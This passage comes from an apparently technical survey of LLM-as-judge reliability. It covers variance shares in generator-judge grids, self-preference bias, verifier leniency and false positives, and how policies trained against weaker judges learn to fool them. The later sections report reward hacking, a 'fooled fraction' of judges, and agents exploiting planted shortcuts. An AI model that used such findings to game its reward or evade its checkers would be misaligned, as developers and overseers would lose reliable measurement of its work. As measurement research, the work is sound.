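The shares so far treat the models in a grid as *fixed effects*, meaning that they describe only those particular models. A *random-effects* analysis treats the models as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. The standard random-effects formulas, applied to EvalDetectBench's mean squares, give a share of about 29% for the judge and about 12% for the generator, close to the original figures.

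The uncertainty is much larger, though. Six judges are a small sample, however many transcripts they read. If judge effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for their variance runs from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same problem in simulated data. Its 7,200 ratings came from only three models, and the estimated variance in the models' severity was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A team that will only ever use those three models can treat them as fixed and avoid this uncertainty, but then its conclusions apply only to those three.

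*Generalizability theory*, which comes from educational testing, extends the model to further sources of variation, called *facets*, such as the question, the wording of the judge's prompt, the judge or the repeat. Each facet and each combination of facets has its own variance. A *G-study* estimates these variances from a pilot grid, and a *D-study* uses them to predict how precise a different design would be.

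Anand applied the theory to about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each under three prompts) by nine judges. For comparing systems, with *n*ᵢ questions, *n*ⱼ judges and *n*ᵣ repeats, the error variance is

*σ*²(system × question)/*n*ᵢ + *σ*²(system × judge)/*n*ⱼ + *σ*²(system × question × judge)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) + *σ*²(noise)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)

The number of questions does not appear under the system-by-judge term, which is the interaction between generator and judge. More questions therefore do nothing to reduce it. The theory defines reliability as the variance between systems divided by that variance plus the error. With a single judge and unlimited questions, reliability levels off at

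*σ*²(system)/(*σ*²(system) + *σ*²(system × judge)).

On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, Anand put this ceiling at 0.60. The usual minimum is 0.80, so no number of questions would have been enough with one judge. Judging answers in pairs instead of scoring them one by one raised the ceiling to 0.986, because the interaction almost disappeared. It also introduced a new bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

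A D-study shows where extra effort would improve reliability most. In Kishore's simulated data, one model with one prompt and one run had a reliability of 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78. Using two prompts with each of two models raised it to 0.88 with only four calls. Kishore chose the underlying variances, so the numbers illustrate the method but provide little evidence about real judges.

Highly reliable judges can still be wrong. Kishore also made the simulated models, but not the simulated human raters, give higher scores to longer responses. The analysis counted that bias as real differences between responses, and the models' scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human average.

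In a grid of exploits, the question facet needs care because generators fail on different questions. A generator that fails only on hard questions may seem persuasive because its mistakes are hard to spot. Adding a term for each question helps if the generators' failures overlap enough. Keeping only the questions that every generator got wrong makes the comparison fairer, but limits it to the hardest questions.

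### Models for yes-or-no verdicts

Most verdicts on a single answer are yes or no, and an additive model of probabilities can predict rates below 0 or above 1. The usual remedy is to add up the effects in log-odds:

log-odds of acceptance = *μ* + *g*ᵢ + *h*ⱼ + *m*ᵢⱼ − *d*

where *d* is the difficulty of getting a wrong answer to that question past a judge. This is a form of *item-response theory*, which examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

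*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a related method, the many-facet Rasch model, for scores on a scale. The model has terms for the generator's ability, the item's difficulty and the judge's severity, plus thresholds between adjacent scores. It prevents a generator from gaining an advantage by drawing a lenient judge. But it has no term for the pairing of generator and judge, so it cannot represent a generator that is good at fooling one judge in particular.

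Researchers can also add one specific kind of interaction. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, fits a logistic regression with a term for each judge, a term for each model that wrote a response, and one term for judge-writer pairs from the same company's model family. Judges were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. A single family term needs far less data than a separate effect for every cell, but it would miss a weakness unrelated to family.

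The choice between probabilities and log-odds can change the shares substantially. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges decide whether replies to 36 risky prompts were safe. The interaction between item and judge accounted for 44% of the variance on the probability scale and 87% in log-odds. The judges called about 94% of the items safe, and the two scales differ most near the ends of the range. Each item was a prompt together with one of four models' replies, so both figures include any interaction between generator and judge, which Messing's method does not separate.

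### When the same models fill both roles

Many grids use the same models as both generators and judges. The *social relations model*, which psychologists use when every member of a group rates every other member, fits this design. It splits a rating into an *actor* effect (how the rater tends to rate people), a *partner* effect (how people tend to rate this person) and a *relationship* effect specific to the pair. In a grid of models, the judge is the actor and the generator is the partner.

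The three parts correspond to *h*, *g* and *m*, but having each model in both roles also lets us estimate two correlations. *Individual reciprocity* is the correlation between a model's actor and partner effects. It would be positive if models that are easy to fool also tended to write convincing wrong answers. *Dyadic reciprocity* is the correlation between the two directions of a pair. It would be positive if two models judged each other unusually leniently, perhaps because they learned from similar data.

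Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019), in *Tutorial*, work through an example with yes-or-no data, in which 33 employees of a technology firm named the colleagues they turned to for advice. The variance was 0.33 between people who asked and 1.03 between people who gave advice, so employees differed more in how many colleagues consulted them than in how many they consulted. About 43% of the variance was specific to pairs. Dyadic reciprocity was high, at 0.73, meaning that people tended to seek advice from those who sought it from them.

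In that model, the 43% mixes relationships with noise, because each employee gave only one answer about each colleague. Gin, Sim and colleagues (2019), in *A Dyadic IRT Model*, solve this by using several questions per pair. For yes-or-no answers, their model comes down to

log-odds = actor + partner + relationship − difficulty of the question.

Results that share only a judge vary together to the extent that judges differ, so their covariance gives an estimate of the judge variance. The generator variance can be estimated in the same way from results that share only a generator. After accounting for the questions, the remaining variance belongs to the relationship between generator and judge. Estimating the reciprocities requires pairs of models that swap roles, so they cannot be estimated from a grid with separate sets of generators and judges.

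*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that show why this matters. Three of the judges also supplied the answers to MT-Bench questions. The entries are average scores out of 10.

| Generator | Qwen 2.5 7B judges | Llama 3.3 70B judges | GPT-5.2 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.10 |

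Zhu and colleagues analysed each generator separately, so they report no shares for the whole grid. Applied to that grid, the method from the invented example gives 22% for the generator, 46% for the judge and 33% for the interaction. EvalDetectBench's comparable interaction share, with the residual left out, was 7.7%. All three models scored their own answers higher than the main effects predict, by 0.91 points for GPT-5.2, 0.51 for Qwen and 0.18 for Llama.

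Favouritism is one possible reason, and discernment is another. GPT-5.2 separates the three models more sharply than any other judge, with 2.57 points between its highest and lowest scores, while Qwen's scores span only 0.15. If GPT-5.2's answers really are the best, a discerning judge will score them well above the others and a poor judge will not. This also produces an interaction, which is largest in GPT-5.2's *self-pair*, the cell where a model judges its own answers. Without gold labels, we cannot tell from the grid how much of the 0.91 is deserved.

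Studies of self-preference disagree about how common it is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, all eight judges favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text in its grids. It also cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight judges favoured themselves and nine did the opposite. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) estimated a separate self-preference effect for each of ten judges and found no significant average effect, but large differences between judges.

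Social researchers normally leave self-pairs out. In a model grid, it seems safer to keep them but give them a separate term. Self-pairs fill a third of the cells in a three-by-three grid but only a sixth in a six-by-six grid, so they can distort small grids most.

### How the choice of cells changes the answer

Removing a single model can reverse a conclusion. Without the strict judge X, the judge's share in the invented grid falls from 64% to 7% and the generator's rises from 30% to 79%. The shares change because the two remaining judges are nearly alike; the generators are no more persuasive than before.

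With real judges too, leaving out the weak ones can shrink an interaction, but it doesn't always. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an older one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling on MT-Bench rose from 0.600 to 0.798. By the formula for the ceiling, the interaction variance fell from about two thirds of the variance between systems to about a quarter. But when Messing used three leading closed models as judges, the item-by-judge interaction's share of the variance was 60.6%, compared with 23.8% for a set that mixed stronger and weaker models.

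The judge's share of the variance also depends on the tasks. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 8.7% of the variance in scores to the judge overall, 43.8% on summarization, and 0.6% on translation. Leaving out one dataset raised the translation figure to 4.8%. Any report of a judge's share should therefore describe the models and tasks used, and a range over several plausible sets of judges would be better still.

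The generator's share may also include the effect of users' requests. In EvalDetectBench, each generator's transcripts came with requests from its own users. Li and colleagues checked this by cutting each transcript down to the user's first message and the model's first reply, then replacing that reply with one written by the judge. The generator's share fell from 2.8% to 1.0%, so most but not all of it came from the model's writing. The ranking also reversed. Transcripts with Claude's replies had looked the least test-like, but the requests from Claude's users looked the most test-like on their own.

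Agents have a similar problem because each usually runs inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. Prasad and colleagues' study of planted shortcuts ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each in its own company's scaffold, then both in a shared one. GPT-5.4's cheating rate went from 50.9% to 58.0% and Sonnet's from 71.1% to 67.0%, but neither change was statistically significant. The scaffold therefore probably explains little of the difference between these two agents, though the researchers did not repeat the test for the other five.

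To save money, some studies vary only one side at a time. In the invented grid, such a study might test all three generators with judge X (15, 21, 30), then all three judges with generator A (15, 39, 39), which fills five cells. An additive model has five unknowns here, a baseline plus two differences on each side, so it fits any five results exactly. It predicts 30 + 39 − 15 = 54 for generator C under judge Z, but the true figure is 72. The study could find this error only by testing combinations it skipped.

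### Telling a gap from a judge effect

Some researchers explain exploits by a *capability gap*, the difference between a measure of the generator's skill and a measure of the judge's. A simple version of the claim starts from

outcome = *a* + *b* × generator skill − *c* × judge skill.

If only the gap matters, a point of generator skill does as much harm as a point of judge skill prevents, so *b* = *c*. If only the judge matters, *b* = 0. With one generator, the term *b* × generator skill is a constant. It merges with *a*, and the data can reveal *c* but not *b*. Made-up numbers show the result:

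| Generator skill | Judge skill | Gap only (*a* = 0.30, *b* = *c* = 0.05) | Judge only (*a* = 0.60, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With only one generator, the two accounts make the same predictions, because the gap is a constant minus the judge's skill. Telling them apart requires a second generator. Adding judges or plotting the outcome against the gap would not help.

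Several generators make a test possible, but a good fit to the gap is still weak evidence. Suppose that only the judge matters, and that skill varies equally and independently on the two sides. The outcome will still have a correlation of 0.71 with the gap, because the judge's skill is half of what makes the gap vary. Rewriting the equation gives a better test:

outcome = *a* + *b* × gap + (*b* − *c*) × judge skill.

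A researcher can include both the gap and the judge's skill as predictors in one model. The coefficient on judge skill should be near zero if only the gap matters, and the coefficient on the gap should be near zero if only the judge's skill matters. The same test applies to the curves that some jailbreak researchers fit to capability gaps.

Self-play has the opposite weakness. If the same skill measure is used for both roles, the gap is always zero, so testing larger models can only estimate *b* − *c*. A flat trend would be consistent with the gap account, but equally consistent with skill having no effect in either role.

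The condition *b* = *c* also assumes that the two skills are measured in the same unit. Scoring the judge's skill out of 100 instead of 10 divides *c* by ten without changing the judge. Exam scores for both models would provide a common unit, but an extra exam point may not add as much to a generator's ability to persuade as to a judge's ability to check. The generators may also differ in ways other than skill, such as training data or style, so two are rarely enough to estimate *b* well.

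If the outcome rises linearly with the gap between the generator's skill and the judge's, there is no interaction. A more skilled generator raises the outcome by the same amount under every judge, and a more skilled judge lowers it by the same amount for every generator, so the gap produces only two main effects. A small interaction share is therefore not evidence against the gap account. An interaction appears only if the effect of the gap changes with its size, as it must when the outcome is a probability close to 0 or 1.

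## Grids of solvers and checkers without training

Researchers can measure how easily a judge passes a generator's ordinary mistakes by testing pairs of generators and judges in a grid, without further training either model and using answers that nobody has optimised against a judge. Each cell shows how weak the judge is against that generator before any later training starts.

### Fifteen generators and fifteen judges

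In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues used the same 15 models as both solvers and checkers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models worked on 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions and 901 reasoning questions in ordinary language, all with known answers.

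Each model wrote 64 answers to every problem. The share it got right was used to measure its capability as both generator and judge, so the two roles have a common unit. The average share across all models measured how easy a problem was. When judging, a model saw a problem and one proposed answer, without being given the correct answer for reference, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

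Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, so the researchers calculated false-positive rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer per problem from each generator.

Judges accepted most correct answers whichever model wrote them, mostly at rates above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest generators. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers a judge accepted, varied much more. It rose with the generator's capability in all three subject areas and under nearly every judge. On maths, for example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B.

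A judge with these rates is a useful filter for the weaker generator and almost useless for the stronger one. Suppose the weaker generator is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either. Keeping only accepted answers cuts the share of wrong answers from 50% to 26% for the weaker generator, but only from 20% to 19% for the stronger one.

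Filtering can bring a weak generator's accuracy close to a strong one's. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

Alibaba made both Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, so the 32% and 83% are not a clean measure of the generator's strength. Some of the increase may come from what the two models share. The general trend is more reliable evidence because it also appears under judges from other companies.

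### Why stronger generators' mistakes pass

Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak generators make obvious errors, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In one of their examples, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the model must find the probability that their sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and answered 100%. The correct answer is 13/18. A judge can reject this response without solving the problem because it contradicts itself.

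To test the idea more widely, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. It found these defects less often in answers from more capable generators. This fits the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini is itself a kind of judge. If it also misses more defects in polished answers, the true decline would be smaller than the measured one. A more direct test would add surface errors to strong generators' answers or remove them from weak generators' answers.

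Errors in the gold labels could also produce part of the trend. If the marking wrongly fails 1% of correct answers, about 1% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct for a generator that is right half the time, and about 16% for one that is right 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues rechecked failed maths answers with other programs and two language models, which should catch misread answers but not mistakes in the answer key. Still, label errors could explain the whole rise from 32% to 83% only if about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" answers were correct, which seems far too many.

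The trend also survived several changes to the judge. It appeared with a 235-billion-parameter model, with two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length, and with a prompt that told Qwen2.5-72B to solve the problem first. (Answering first worked far better in Zhou's self-play experiments, where the judge could solve almost every problem and its answer had to match the generator's.)

### When a stronger judge helps

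Zhou and colleagues scored judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Across all problems, more capable models were better judges, but this relationship changes when the problems are divided by difficulty, as these approximate figures for maths show.

| Average success on the problem | Judge | Judge's own success | Balanced accuracy |
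|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 40–50% | A less capable model | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 0.75 |

More capable models were no better at judging the harder problems. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved roughly linearly with capability. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1. Problem-solving scores therefore don't measure everything that makes a good judge, which is a problem for any account based on a capability gap measured by those scores.

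Balanced accuracy also counts errors unrelated to exploits. Problem difficulty mainly made judges reject correct answers and had no consistent effect on the false-positive rate. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so a judge that got 1/5 would reject a correct answer of 1/3. In the hard set, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own working in 39.1% of its wrongful rejections.

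This habit can make a judge worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks the same wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer and, if the two wrong options are equally common, accepts half of the wrong answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.25.

The benefit of a better judge also depended on the generator. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B shrank as generators became stronger, and with strong generators neither judge raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. When the strongest generator answered the language-reasoning questions, both judges accepted more than half of its wrong answers, and GPT-4o accepted more of them than Qwen2.5-7B did. A linear effect of the capability gap would not produce this interaction between judge and generator.

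All these models are well behind the best models of late 2026. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to those stronger models than the rates are.

### Judges in teams of agents

Checking an agent's work takes more than reading a short solution. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided software and data tasks among three agents. (This is not the Kim of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.) A planner read the full requirements, an executor did the work, and a verifier decided whether the result passed. Operating-system permissions kept each agent to its role. The verifier could read the requirements, the files and the executor's test logs, but it could not run anything. A fixed grading script supplied the gold label.

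Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini filled the roles in every combination, making 27 teams. Each team attempted 25 tasks three times, for a total of 2,025 runs. Verifiers accepted 49.4% of the work that failed the script's check but rejected only 6.6% of the work that passed it.

The 49.4% covers only 1,083 runs, because the other 942 ended without a valid verdict after software errors, timeouts or unfinished verifier turns. Counting each missing verdict as the rejection of a failing submission lowers the false-positive rate to 22.3%. Kim and colleagues report the 22.3% for all the verifiers together, but we can use their counts to calculate the same rate for each verifier, since each model served as verifier in 675 runs.

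| Verifier | Runs with a verdict | False-positive rate | Counting missing verdicts as rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 60% | 24% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 199 | 77% | 15% |

The ranking reverses. Gemini-3 Flash was the most lenient verifier when it gave a verdict, but it failed to give one in 70% of its runs. The pooled rate of 49.4% is also weighted towards GPT-5.4 Mini, which supplied half of the verdicts. The unweighted average of the three rates is 58%.

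A check on the grading script gives a better comparison because all three models judged the same 285 runs. The script passed 14% of them. Without seeing its results, Gemini-3 Flash passed 53%, Haiku 11% and GPT-5.4 Mini 10%. Gemini's leniency therefore looks real. Haiku's is harder to interpret, because it was strict here but accepted 60% of failing work as a team member. In the team, it often approved submissions without inspecting the executor's evidence, so the problem may be how it carried out the role more than its ability to recognise bad work.

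Kim and colleagues break down the false positives by verifier but not by executor, so their figures cannot show how much the executor contributed or whether verifiers were more lenient towards work from their own model. The verifiers in the table also did not judge the same submissions, because a verifier could send work back for changes.

A few badly written graders do not seem to explain the weakness, because the false-positive rate was still 38.7% on a subset of tasks that had passed extra checks. Human verifiers were lenient too. In 11 sessions where people took the same roles, the verifier approved every submission, although the median submission met only 83% of the script's checks.

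### When one model fills both roles

The best-known interaction in these grids occurs when the judge is the same model as the generator or comes from the same family. In an early essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, a model's scores for its own rewritten essays rose above the human ratings. Scores were less inflated with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and the human ratings of GPT-4's later drafts kept rising.

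This suggests that larger models are less prone to the problem, but the comparison changed both the author and the judge at once. GPT-4 may have written better essays, judged them better, or both. Pan and colleagues did not test mixed pairs, such as GPT-4 judging GPT-3.5's essays, which could have separated these possibilities.

They also found that when author and judge both saw three earlier drafts instead of one, the judge's scores moved further from the human ratings. Length alone cannot explain the inflation, because the pairs with mismatched histories saw more text in total than the pair that saw one draft each, yet showed no significant inflation.

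Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge relied on the same shortcuts. The judge's scores agreed well with human ratings for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the judge's scores kept rising while the human ratings levelled off or fell. But using the same model in both roles was not enough to inflate the judge's scores, since a copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the conversation gave scores close to the human raters'.

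Presentation also seems to matter for factual and reasoning errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models that checked their own work. On average, 64.5% of their errors remained after the check, but the models caught the same errors when these appeared to come from an outside source.

### Favouritism or quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate a judge's favouritism towards its own answers from real quality. Nine models each answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained people also rated each answer. The researchers then fitted the equation

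judge's score = *α* + *δ* + *β* × human score + *γ* × own + *λ* × family + *η* + error

*α* is a baseline, *δ* is the judge's general leniency and *β* is how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. *η* allows for differences between the qualities being scored. *γ* is self-bias, the extra score a judge gives its own answer compared with another model's answer that people rated equally highly.

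In the paper's example, *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people rate an answer at 0.5, the judge gives it 0.40 when another model wrote it and 0.65 when the judge wrote it.

On the real data, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings predicted. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models from their own families.

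This is a clear improvement on comparing raw scores, but the equation has no main effect for the generator. If every judge rated GPT-4o's style more highly than people do, GPT-4o's *γ* would be positive even if GPT-4o scored its own answers exactly as the other judges did. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked whether answer length, one such feature of style, changed the results. A separate term for each generator would account for all such features.

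Noise in the human ratings can also look like bias. If a judge scores everything accurately and its own answers are 0.10 better than the others, it has no self-bias. But if noise in the ratings halves the estimated *β* from 1 to 0.5, the equation attributes only 0.05 of the difference to quality and the other 0.05 to self-bias. Averaging the ratings of three people reduces this error but doesn't remove it. All three gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

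A judge may favour any model that resembles it, even one from outside its own family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares judges' scores with how similarly the judge and the scored model answer, adjusted for the agreement that high accuracy alone would produce. The average correlation was 0.84. Some of this correlation could reflect quality, since weak models tend to be both less accurate and less similar to a capable judge.

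The study therefore calculates partial correlations, which compare the parts of score and similarity that accuracy does not predict. The relationship between score and similarity remained significant for every judge. In a regression on accuracy and similarity, each raised the score, and similarity mattered more for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters. This control is coarser than the one in *Play Favorites* because it uses each model's overall accuracy instead of a rating for each answer, so it can't account for differences in answer quality between equally accurate models.

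### What gold labels add

Tasks with known answers allow a stricter comparison. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. It compared how models judge themselves, other models in their family, and models from other families. It calculated false-positive rates from wrong answers only, so a generator that is right more often does not automatically make its judge look biased.

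They also measured *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy. In the notation used for pass rates, this is

gain = *pt*/*r* − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)/*r*.

The gain is zero if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. To test whether the measure predicts real improvements, Lu and colleagues had generators try again, up to ten times, until the judge accepted an answer. The predictions matched the results better as the number of permitted attempts increased.

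Gains were generally largest when the judge and generator came from different model families and smallest when they were the same model. More accurate models had higher false-positive rates on their own answers and on answers from their own family, but slightly lower rates on answers from other families.

Favouritism may explain only part of that pattern. When models judge themselves, stronger judges are always paired with stronger generators. In Zhou and colleagues' grid, nearly all judges pass stronger generators' mistakes more often, so the rate at which self-pairs pass mistakes should rise with model strength even without favouritism. The gain has a similar problem because it cannot exceed 1 − *p*. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from judging itself, but it may have much more room to improve a weaker generator from another family. A fairer test would first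 estimate each generator's main effect and then check whether the self-pairs still stand out.

Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gains from self-judging. A model that has already checked its work while solving a problem may gain little from a second check. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

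The similarity between solutions provides some further evidence. In 108 pairings of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, and the gains in those pairings were smaller. Simple self-preference cannot explain this, because no model judged itself or its own family. But strong models may write solutions that resemble one another, so generator strength could again explain part of the relationship.

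These studies make it likely that some judges are too lenient towards their own answers or those of similar models. It is less certain how much of that leniency is specific to the pairing of generator and judge, because none of the three designs fully removes the generator's main effect.

### Judges trained on older answers

Checking again with the same judge does little to fix a shared weakness, and neither does adding similar judges to a panel. Han works through a case in which half of all answers are wrong, and the judge accepts every correct answer and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. If repeated verdicts were independent, only 0.2% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. If two verdicts on the same wrong answer correlate at 0.3, 4.7% of the answers that pass are wrong.

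The later checks help less because the mistakes that remain are the ones the judge tends to accept. Han concludes that tests of a judge must use mistakes made by the generator it will check. But that generator keeps changing as developers release new models.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured the effect on models trained specifically as judges. They divided generators into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of competition-style maths problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. Each test item paired a correct answer with a wrong one from the same generator, and the judge had to pick the correct answer. The researchers trained three models as judges, each with three methods.

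All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers did worse on the stronger group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the stronger group's answers improved all nine judges' performance on those answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The differences reported for Llama-3.1-8B, trained with direct preference optimisation, form a two-by-two table, with entries in percentage points above or below the older judge's accuracy on the weaker generators' answers.

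| | Weaker generators | Stronger generators |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on weaker generators | 0 | −5.5 |
| Judge trained on stronger generators | +0.2 | +1.5 |

If the newer answers were simply harder to judge, both judges would do worse on them. Only the older judge did. Its accuracy fell by 5.5 points, whereas the newer judge's rose by 1.3, an interaction of 6.8 points. In eight of the nine cases, the judge trained on stronger generators was more accurate on their answers than on the weaker ones'. So at least part of what looks like a strong generator's ability to fool a judge can come from outdated training of the judge. (The newer answers may also come from a different mix of questions, because each item needs one success and one failure.)

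Singh and colleagues recovered much of the loss by continuing to train the older judges on newer answers. The drop shrank from 5.5 to 2.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6 to 0.4 for Ministral-8B and from 3.2 to 0.8 for Mistral-24B. For the two Mistral models, the updated judge came within a point of a new judge trained only on the newer answers.

### Why the starting rate is not enough

Singh and colleagues varied the generators but trained none of them on the judge's verdicts. With such training, the starting false-positive rates can be a poor guide to the final ones. In Zhou's self-play experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model started with a much lower false-positive rate on its own answers than the 4-billion-parameter model, but ended with a slightly higher one.

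A starting rate depends on how often the generator makes each kind of mistake, and training changes those frequencies. Two judges could each accept 30% of a generator's wrong answers, and so have the same 0.30 in the grid, but respond differently to training. Suppose the first accepts every kind of mistake 30% of the time, while the second always accepts one kind, which makes up 30% of the mistakes, and rejects all the others. The generator gains nothing against the first judge by changing the kind of mistake it makes, but it could raise the second judge's rate to 100% by making only the kind that judge accepts.

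Asking each judge for two verdicts on every answer would distinguish the judges, since the second would always give the same verdict both times. This test would not show whether the generator can learn to make only that kind of mistake, or how many training steps it would need.

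## Training generators against judges of different strength

Only a training run shows how quickly a policy learns to exploit a judge and how far it gets. On the *gap account*, both depend on the capability gap between policy and judge, so a judge that works today will fail once the policy becomes good enough. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe reward hacking as a problem that "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On the *judge account*, both depend on the judge's skill and very little on the policy's. A developer who trains a stronger policy could then keep the old judge, whereas on the gap account every new policy would need a better one.

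### Reward models in 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an early comparison from OpenAI, trained policies to follow instructions using scores from *reward models*, judges that give each answer a number. Developers normally train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Because human labels are expensive, the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the gold labels instead. This model labelled the pairs used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and scored the answers of the policies trained against them.

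As training went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. In reinforcement learning it followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

where *R* is the gain in gold score. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those it started with. With the policy held at 1.2B, larger reward models had a smaller *β*, while *α* stayed about the same.

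The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero, at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1), and its value there is *β* times that distance. If *α* is 1 (a made-up value), lowering *β* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79. A better judge, which has a smaller *β*, therefore allows more training before the gold score starts to fall, and the policy reaches a higher gold score.

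Gao and colleagues then compared a 1.2B policy with a 6B one. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same. This surprised the researchers, who thought a larger policy might over-optimise much faster. The larger policy also moved less far from its starting point in the same number of steps.

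This supports the judge account, but two policy sizes on one kind of task can easily miss a trend, as the researchers acknowledge. (They also mention internal findings that contradict one of their results. Wang takes this to be the result on policy size, but the remark concerns how much data a reward model needs before it starts to improve.)

### Twelve pairings

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the source of the wrong sum about Randy's pictures, tests the two accounts directly. Wang used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 policies. Before this training, the 0.5B model solved 33% of new problems and the 1.5B model solved 61%. The eight judges were frozen models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2 families. The smaller policy trained against seven of them and the larger one against five, giving 12 policy-judge pairs with two to four runs each.

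Judges start with different false-positive rates, so Wang measured how much of the remaining room each policy used up. If *f*₀ is the false-positive rate before training and *f* the rate later on, the *fooled fraction* is

*h* = (*f* − *f*₀)/(1 − *f*₀).

For the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge, the rate rose from 0.218 to 0.54, so *h* is 0.322/0.782, or 0.41. *Onset* is the first training step at which *h* reaches a threshold and stays there for two five-step windows. The onsets below use a threshold of 0.3. The *plateau* is the average of *h* over steps 101 to 150, although under one Llama judge *h* kept rising after that.

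| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | Onset | Plateau | AUC, 1.5B policy | Onset | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 14.0 | 0.975 | 0.677 | 17.0 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 17.4 | 0.816 | 0.808 | 22.5 | 0.654 |
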